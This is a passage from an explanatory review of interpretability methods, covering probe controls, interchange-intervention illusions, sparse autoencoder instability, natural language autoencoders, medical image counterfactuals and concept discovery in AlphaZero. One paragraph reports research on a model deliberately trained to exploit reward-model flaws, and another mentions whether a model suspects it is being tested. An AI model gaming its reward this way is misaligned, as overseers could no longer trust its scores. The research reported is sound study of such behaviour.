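The untrained copy of Othello-GPT was one kind of control. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another, which keeps the network the same but makes the labels meaningless. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label, so "run" might always be category 17. Nothing about a word explains its label, so a probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label.

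A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. In an invented example, a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a small one scores 96% and 70%. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the small one, so the small probe gives better evidence about the network.

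Random labels are good at exposing a probe that memorises, but they would not necessarily have corrected the Othello hypothesis, because the trained network did contain the information needed to work out the colours and the non-linear probe only had to combine it. Limiting the probe's power helps with that problem, though researchers disagree about how strict the limit should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list several proposals, including measuring accuracy against complexity, and say that the debate was never resolved. A limit alone would not have been enough here. The linear probes' failure was correct evidence against a linear code for black and white, but researchers needed new labels to find out what the model stored instead.

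The images that define a concept can also mislead a researcher. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same networks using different collections of labelled images, and found that the explanations could be very different. It also found that many of the concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network uses those concepts to identify the classes.

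Suppose someone defines TCAV's "striped" concept with photographs of people in striped shirts. The direction for "striped" may then partly represent people. TCAV's statistical test changes the random pictures but keeps the same concept pictures, so a direction that mixes stripes with people could pass every time. A researcher would need to repeat the test with striped fabric, fences and fish, or include people in plain shirts among the comparison images. If the network is responding to stripes, the result should hold in both cases.

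### An edit that works by the wrong route

Interventions are supposed to show what the network uses, but swapping activations along a chosen direction can produce exactly the predicted output by switching on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024).

A wrong hypothesis can pass its test even in a network with only three hidden numbers, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The network copies its input $x$ into $h_1$ and $h_3$, leaves $h_2$ at zero, and calculates its output as $2h_2 + h_3$. The output is therefore always $x$ and comes entirely from $h_3$. Changing $h_1$ would have no effect on the output, but $h_2$ would affect it if it were not zero.

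Now suppose a researcher believes that the network stores $x$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$. To test this, they run the network on 1 and replace the part of the activation that lies along this direction with the matching part from a run on 5. The two activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Their difference along this direction is $(2, 2, 0)$, so the edited activation is $(3, 2, 1)$.

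| What the researcher swaps | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the hypothesis is wrong. Only $h_2$ affects the output, and it is the same for both inputs, while $h_1$ differs between them. Mixing the two makes the difference in $h_1$ change $h_2$, which then changes the output. The risk is greater when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search does not exclude such mixtures.

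In this example, swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately exposes the mixture, because neither changes the output alone. Makelov's group found similar illusions in language models, both in recalling facts and in working out who receives something in a sentence. According to Sutter and colleagues, a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop interchange interventions, co-wrote both the Makelov paper and the reply.

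### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Interchange interventions need a map between the network and the proposed algorithm. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers often apply a reversible function $\phi$ to the activations first, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then undo the function. If $h_a$ is the activation on the original input and $h_{a'}$ the one on the source input, the edited activation is

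$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_a), \phi(h_{a'}))\big)$$

Most studies restrict $\phi$ to rotations or similar linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that the test becomes trivial if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables.

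In the network that adds $x$, $y$ and $z$, an ordinary swap can test whether a layer stores $x + y$ or $x + z$. With the input (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), the output after the swap should be 12 if the layer stores $x + y$ and 15 if it stores $x + z$.

An unrestricted $\phi$ can make both claims pass. Each input produces a different activation, so $\phi$ can work like a lookup table. For the second claim, it maps the source activation to the input (4, 5, 9), calculates $4 + 9 = 13$, and writes 13 in the coordinate for $x + z$. It uses the other coordinates to record which input produced the activation. After the swap, the coordinates describe the input (1, 2, 3) together with $x + z = 13$. No real input has this combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to any unused activation that makes the later layers output 15. Another lookup table could do the same for 12, so in both cases the map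 can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps gave the predicted output essentially every time, even in models with random weights, and largely did so in two small trained models that can't do the task. These networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the problem also occurs in practice where the proof doesn't apply. With a linear map, swaps gave the predicted output nearly every time only once the model had been fully trained.

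A flexible map can also hide a real finding. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation, a test with linear maps found the proposed variables in the early layers but much less clearly in the third. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so the test no longer showed where the variables were.

Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps makes the test somewhat informative again, because a rotation applies the same transformation to every activation and so can't memorise individual inputs. But this assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept this for small recurrent networks, but know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable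 non-linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

A map can also be tested on new data. Sutter and colleagues trained one on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this kind of failure matters most. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets a researcher control the output, but they don't think this makes the algorithm a good explanation.

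Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, for example that both pairs match. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also be able to do this with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If the child is only using a lookup table for shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect this. An explanation that correctly predicts the answers for arrows has therefore passed a harder test than one that fits only the cases used to find it.

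### When the data change

An experiment with 270 small transformers shows that new data can also change the result of an intervention. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained the networks to classify sequences of brackets. Every training sequence either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. They then tested the networks on sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested.

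All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar data, but they gave different answers on the new sequences. Most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A few checked only whether the sequence began with an opening bracket, a shortcut they didn't rely on for familiar data.

The researchers looked for attention heads that track where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which never happens in a nested sequence. Two- and three-layer networks in which such a head appeared on familiar data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new data. The obvious hypothesis is that these heads carry out the rule.

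To test this, the researchers removed the heads' patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. For heads that consistently pick out violations, this ablation made networks worse at applying the nesting rule to new sequences, as expected. Another type of head picks out violations or non-violations depending on how the sequence ends. Removing those patterns made networks better at applying the rule, even though the presence of these heads was a sign that a network had learned nesting.

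On familiar data, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Across the networks, its effects on familiar and new data correlated at just 0.24. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar data could easily conclude that the patterns don't matter. The team suggests that networks may have backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

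This complicates the case for judging explanations by their predictions. The hypothesis that these heads carry out the nesting check led to a useful and correct prediction, that networks with the heads tend to check nesting, but the hypothesis was false for one type of head. To support a claim about a mechanism, a researcher therefore needs to run the intervention on new data as well as predict what the network will do. This is fairly easy with bracket sequences because the possible rules are known. With a large language model, it is much harder to know which new inputs would separate the rival explanations.

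### What a pass is worth

Vilas and colleagues attribute misleading top-down findings to insufficiently tested assumptions, since several mechanisms can produce the same observation. Their account fits these cases better than the stronger claim that starting from a hypothesis guarantees confirming it. The linear probes did poorly on black and white even though the researchers were looking for those labels, and linear maps gave worse matches in networks that hadn't learned the task. The findings became misleading when a more flexible probe or map could make up for a poor match, or when an experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations.

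A pass is therefore strong evidence only against the alternatives that would have failed. Before running the test, a researcher should write down at least one serious rival hypothesis and choose an input or intervention for which that rival predicts a different result. Random labels, restricted maps and separate swaps each help test for a known kind of rival, and all can be used within a top-down approach. Nanda and colleagues' correction was also top-down, since they named a new pair of concepts and tested them with the simplest available probe.

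Coming up with a rival hypothesis is harder. The first Othello study had an untrained control and a successful intervention, but neither pointed to the possibility that the model represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", which someone had to think of by considering whose turn it was.

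## Do open-ended methods escape the researcher's assumptions?

Open-ended methods are attractive because they could supply candidate concepts, such as "mine" and "yours" in Othello, that no one has thought of beforehand. Vilas and colleagues doubt that such methods start without a theory. Someone still decides which components to examine, at what level of detail, under which conditions and for which behaviours. A person or a language model then has to interpret the results.

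Vilas and colleagues think these hidden choices are riskier than a stated hypothesis, because people rarely test an assumption they haven't noticed. In their example, some researchers looked for understandable representations in single neurons because earlier studies had done so. An automated search over neurons is built on the same choice, so it can't show that the useful unit was a direction spread across many neurons.

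Neuroscience has already tried a radical version of the bottom-up approach. Projects such as the Human Connectome Project aimed to map the brain's connections in great detail, and supporters expected the map to lead to explanations of mental abilities. Vilas and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin's verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason they give is that a brain circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function, so a list of circuits doesn't provide a list of functions. The other is that there are too many parts and processes to study them all, so researchers chose among them using ideas they already had.

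Researchers can record every number a neural network computes, edit any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain. But both reasons still apply. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and a layer contains infinitely many directions, so a bottom-up method needs some rule for choosing among them.

### What the settings of a sparse autoencoder decide

For a sparse autoencoder, that rule depends on how many features the researcher lets it learn (the dictionary size) and how sparse the researcher chooses to make its descriptions.

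Dictionary size affects how specific the features are, since a larger SAE can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of an SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The narrow feature can activate on "lion" in place of the broad one, which would puzzle someone who expected the letter feature to activate on every word that starts with L.

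Sparsity affects whether an SAE learns combined features such as "red and round". An SAE limited to one feature per activation does best with the combined feature, but with two it can represent "red" and "round" separately.

### Different seeds, different features

SAE training also starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired up features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

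Only 42% of the features were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even after nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features had appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its partner in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features, and that the features it finds are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

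Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more order in these differences. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

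Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about surface details, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

Unstable features from different runs also tended to lie in the same region of activation space, which suggests that the SAEs represented the same thing in different ways. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three directions 120° apart, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and a second SAE learns the three opposite directions. No pair across the two SAEs has a cosine similarity above 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. Yet either SAE can reconstruct any activation in the plane. For example, the second can reconstruct $(1, 0)$ by adding $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data,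 but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

The researcher's settings change how much the result depends on the seed. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size:

| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
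| Keeps the $k$ largest | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the $k$ largest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the $k$ largest | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The older SAE design with a sparsity penalty gives a much more repeatable set of features but a worse reconstruction. Longer training doesn't make every feature stable, since about 8% in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones that recur helps, but it requires training several SAEs.

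The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction after 5 million tokens was already close to that of the larger run, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction could easily stop training too early.

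Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they used. Choosing activations that were far apart usually gave features with better-scoring labels, while random sampling gave better reconstructions. A researcher who chooses between better label scores and better reconstructions therefore also indirectly chooses which features will appear.

### Good labels for an untrained network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights to test whether features whose labels score well reflect something the network learned.

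"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fitted to trained and randomly initialised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and each label's score measured how well it helped a language model recognise the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

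One possible reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. The token "lion" enters a network as the same list of numbers each time. Random weights scramble that list consistently, so an SAE may still be able to pick out "lion". As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's numbers with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the label scores fell close to chance. They leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure of text or also make it easier for an SAE to find.

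SAEs do learn different features from trained and random networks, but the average label score didn't capture the difference. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few, even in late layers. In the trained models, later features responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Retraining the SAE with new seeds is a better check, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed when they used a randomly initialised GPT-2.

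### Right theme, wrong details

A natural language autoencoder has no fixed list of features, but it assumes that an activation can be described in a few hundred words. The text it produces contains many false claims, which Fraser-Taliante and colleagues call confabulations. They found that the confabulations stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

The false claims usually have the right theme. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, the NLA wrongly described the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific set of royal annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check many of the NLA's claims against the source text. Claims about the general subject were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details.

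The training objective helps explain this, because naming a Korean source may bring the reconstruction closer to "Korean historical records" whether or not the text names that source. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction suffered most from losing true claims, less from losing false but related ones, and least from losing unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

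The researchers trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They tested this rule on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But nearby activations reflect almost the same text, so they could produce the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers also tested the rule only on claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Reading the input doesn't show whether the model suspects it is being tested, so applying the rule to that kind of claim is an extrapolation.

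The researcher's choices also affect what an NLA reports. It keeps the style of the Claude-written summaries used to start its training, and it reads only the one layer the researcher picks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a model that developers had deliberately taught to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores its answers. Explanations from an NLA at a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the specific habits that resulted. The team had picked the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have no such finding to guide them.

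### What an image generator adds

An image generator's tendency to draw some changes rather than others is called its image prior, and it depends on the generator's training images. Suppose a classifier labels a brain scan "tumour" whenever one small area is bright. A generator trained on real scans may never brighten that area alone, because bright areas in its training images come with swelling. When it adds both brightness and swelling, the label changes, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on swelling.

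*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as explaining one black box with another. StylEx's classifier-specific training reduces the problem, but the generator can still make other changes at the same time.

Kelly and colleagues instead make counterfactuals without a generator:

1. They take images that the classifier labels diseased and cover up different parts of each one, to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label.
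2. For a new image labelled healthy, they find the most similar diseased image and collect the values of its important pixels.
3. They select a small rectangle in the healthy image and gradually move its pixels towards those values until the label changes.
4. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues compared their method with two generators on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. Within fixed limits on how much an image could change, the best version of their method flipped the classifier's label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, more than either generator. One generator flipped most of the labels on the brain scans, but its outputs closely resembled each other whatever scan it started from. A strong image prior could cause that, although they note that a shortcut in the classifier might contribute.

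Scoring the methods by how little they change an image favours one that makes small local edits. The generators succeeded more often on the skin images when larger changes were allowed. The new method also has its own assumptions, including the distance measure, the shape of the edited area and the collection of diseased images. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss kinds of evidence that are rare in that collection.

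They also drop the requirement that the result look realistic. This can be useful in an audit, because a doctor would want to know if a meaningless smudge makes the classifier predict disease. But people may be unable to tell what the edit means, as with adversarial examples.

### Who decides what is unexpected

CHIVE finds behaviours without being told what to look for, but Claude Opus 4.6 decides which ones are worth investigating. It rates each behaviour from 1 to 5 for how unexpected it is, and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 3. When given only written instructions, Claude chose behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues found uninteresting and too similar. They revised the prompt many times and created a pool of 185 examples to guide Claude, which took more manual work than any other part of the pipeline.

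"Unexpected" here therefore means flagged as surprising by Opus, as adjusted to the authors' taste, which is different from not being on a researcher's prior list. Opus might flag a mistake that every programmer knows about, or fail to flag one that would surprise a specialist.

The pipeline also selects for behaviours that are easy to explain. Its 30% threshold excludes rare but serious failures. To build their test set, Karvonen and colleagues then removed results that didn't reproduce, edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours without a concrete cause. They wanted to exclude results such as a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial edits to the prompt.

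For Gemma-3-27B, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims cut the number of claims about the effects of edits from 4,433 to 1,294. Most of the reduction came from the test for a concrete cause and the balancing. The filters make sense for a test set, since nobody could be expected to predict why Sarah became Anna. But anyone who looked only at the remaining cases would overestimate how often a model's odd behaviour has a clear trigger in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues report that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause.

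They released the unfiltered claims and found that their main conclusions also held for them. This larger set still includes only behaviours that Opus flagged and explanations that a judge scored at least 8 out of 10.

### Assumptions about form and content

Supporters of open-ended methods can accept that these methods make assumptions, but argue that the assumptions concern the form of the answer and leave its content much more open than a named concept does. An SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear, and an NLA assumes that words can describe an activation. A probe for "the user is Russian" can only measure how strongly an activation matches that concept, while an NLA could, without a change of settings, give the answer as Russian, Arabic or something unrelated to language.

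Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They examined five conversations in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned the other foreign languages. They used the same kind of tool throughout, so the differences must have come from the activations.

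Repeated SAE training supports the same reply. Trained and random networks don't give equally repeatable features, as they should if the method's assumptions determined the content. But changing the seed tests only one source of variation. All 96 main SAEs had the same dictionary size, sparsity and training data, so a feature produced by those settings could reappear every time and be mistaken for a property of the network.

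Assumptions about form can also exclude some content. If a concept occupies a plane of activation space, an SAE has to divide it into separate directions, and several divisions may work equally well. An NLA produces a description for every activation, including those that are hard to describe well in words.

Comparing methods that make different assumptions is a stronger check than repeating one method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLAs' descriptions. The comparison was rough because these descriptions are often more specific than the broad concepts that SAE features represent. It therefore supports the descriptions' themes more than their details.

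## What each approach has found that nobody was looking for

Leaving a question open-ended is useful only if it leads to some answers the researcher wouldn't have listed in advance. Researchers have reported such findings from all three approaches. Their reports rarely include a list of expected answers written beforehand, so we have to judge how surprising a finding was from what people in the field already knew.

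### Make-up, X-ray exposure and skin texture

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. StylEx searches an image generator's settings for visible changes that affect a classifier. They used cataract detection as a check, because doctors can already see cataracts in photographs of the eye. StylEx found two signs that doctors know, including the spokes that one kind of cataract forms in the lens.

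Another classifier used the same kind of photograph to predict whether a patient had a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It responded to faint blood vessels on the surface of the eye, as doctors would expect, but also to eyeliner. When StylEx drew thicker, denser eyeliner, the predicted probability of low haemoglobin rose, and so did the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the expert panel suspected that the classifier had learned to associate make-up with low haemoglobin because both are linked to sex and age.

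Eyeliner wouldn't appear on a list of the signs of anaemia. A researcher who tested for possible confounders would probably have included sex, and might have found that the classifier's predictions tracked it. But that test wouldn't have revealed the role of make-up, which a clinic can address, for example by asking patients to remove it before the photograph.

Lang and colleagues also found that the exposure of a chest X-ray affected the predicted probability of an abnormality. They report in the abstract that underexposed images raised it, but describe darker, overexposed images in the detailed results, so the direction is unclear. The panel suggested that hospital staff often use portable machines for the sickest patients, and that these machines produce images of more variable exposure. A radiologist could plausibly have suspected the type of machine beforehand. The explanation is also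 easy to test by checking whether exposure still affects the prediction among images from one type of machine.

The retinal finding is harder to classify. Doctors don't learn to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Using StylEx, Lang and colleagues found that the predicted probability that the patient was male rose when they made the blood vessels of the choroid, a layer behind the retina, more visible. They describe the differences they found as previously unknown, but earlier research had suggested a difference in the choroid in the opposite direction. Someone who knew that research could have listed the choroid but would have got the direction wrong.

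This was an early demonstration, and an attribute found this way is still a hypothesis. Someone would have to photograph the same people with and without real eyeliner to learn whether the classifier responds to it. They would also have to examine the patients' records to learn why eyeliner and low haemoglobin go together in the data.

The panel's explanations need particular care, because a group of experts can usually explain a result either way. In photographs of the eye, a thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of high long-term blood sugar. This puzzled the panel, since both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. They suggested that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were healthier. That may be true, but if the ring had raised the prediction,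 age would have explained the result just as well.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a more controlled procedure for reading such images. They audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, on telling melanoma from harmless skin lesions that look like it. For each photograph, a generator drew one version the classifier scored as benign and another it scored as malignant. Comparing the two versions guards against changes the generator makes to every image, since those would appear in both. In a randomised, blinded analysis, two dermatologists independently judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and recorded the differences they saw.

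The dermatologists expected darker pigment to matter, and they noted it in most pairs for every classifier. They also found that some classifiers responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and to the colour balance of the photograph, which DeGrave and colleagues say nobody had reported before. The team already knew that classifiers might rely on artefacts in skin photographs, such as ruler marks, dark corners and patients' clothing. A researcher who tested only those would have missed skin texture and colour balance.

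How often the dermatologists noted an attribute is only a rough guide to its importance. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the count also depends on what the generator tends to change and what the dermatologists can see. A colour shift too slight for anyone to notice could still strongly affect a classifier. Once someone suspects colour balance, they can easily test it by shifting the colours of a real photograph and running the classifier again.

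### Known and new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Two studies have looked for concepts in its network. One started from a list of concepts that chess players use, and the other tried to find concepts that they don't.

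McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, had reason to doubt that they would find human concepts in the network. Earlier researchers had found such concepts in other networks, but those networks had learned from human data and didn't outperform people. AlphaZero might have reached its strength with concepts unlike ours.

In the version published a year later, McGrath and colleagues (2022) describe probes for 116 concepts they had coded themselves, along with parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For many of these concepts, a linear probe made much better predictions from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board or from a network with random weights. This result was surprising, but it didn't reveal an unexpected property in the sense used here, because the researchers had chosen every concept before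 testing for it.

One probe's errors did lead to something that wasn't on the list. The probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, and McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe rated white's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 white could capture black's queen.

Suppose Black has just taken White's queen, worth nine points, and White will take Black's queen on the next move. A formula that adds up the values of the pieces on the board puts White nine points behind, but a player who looks one move ahead sees an even game. Stockfish can use the simple formula because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

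McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest that the network looks ahead a little. They also point out that their probe for whether one side is threatening checkmate becomes more accurate all the way through the network. Both results come from probes, so an intervention would be a stronger test. Even so, the finding shows what a stated hypothesis can reveal. The 12 positions stood out only because the researchers had a definite number to compare with each prediction. A catalogue of features contains no predictions about positions, so it has no such errors to inspect.

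The same study compared AlphaZero's training with the history of human chess and found that the range of first moves changed in opposite directions. Between 1400 and 1800, recorded human games nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn, and players later adopted a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down. On a scale from 0 bits (one move is certain) to 4.32 bits (all 20 are equally likely), human openings rose from 0.33 to 1.87, while AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 to 2.86. The human record mostly leaves out beginners, which may explain part of the difference.

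For most concepts on the list, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something the list didn't cover. McGrath and colleagues also decomposed the activations without labels, and could not explain most of the factors they found in the later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. The team included several authors of the earlier study. Their method has four steps:

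1. **Choose difficult positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves.
2. **Find a direction.** From each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

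$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

 where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

3. **Check that it can be taught.** They collected other positions that fit the direction, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on the right moves for some of them, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.
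4. **Check that it is new.** They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's activations on human games, and again from patterns in its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Out of 1,000 candidate directions, about 17 would survive both filters. The last filter measures novelty against human games instead of a list of concepts. This makes it less subjective, but a direction could pass because it represents an idea that human players know but rarely use.

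To find out whether people could learn the concepts, the team recruited four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave (Schut et al., 2023, preprint). Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

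| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In a puzzle on one of the eight, set before the lesson, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour leaves black's king slightly exposed. White can then give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses without the detour. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

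The 2023 preprint also describes a failure with another concept, which involved giving up a pawn to gain space on the board. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

The overall improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero controlled for this by training another copy on random positions, and that copy improved less. The grandmaster study had no equivalent control, such as a lesson on puzzles from unrelated concepts. Kramnik had also co-written the study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one player already had experience of analysing AlphaZero's games.

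A researcher working from a list of concepts could hardly have found these directions, since a probe needs labelled examples and nobody can label positions for an idea that has no name. But nobody can say exactly what the ideas are. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as a way of exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture everything. Players already knew the concept's elements separately, but the combination was new. McGrath and colleagues could say precisely what their probes measured, but they could only probe for concepts that people had already defined.

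### Rhymes and Russian replies

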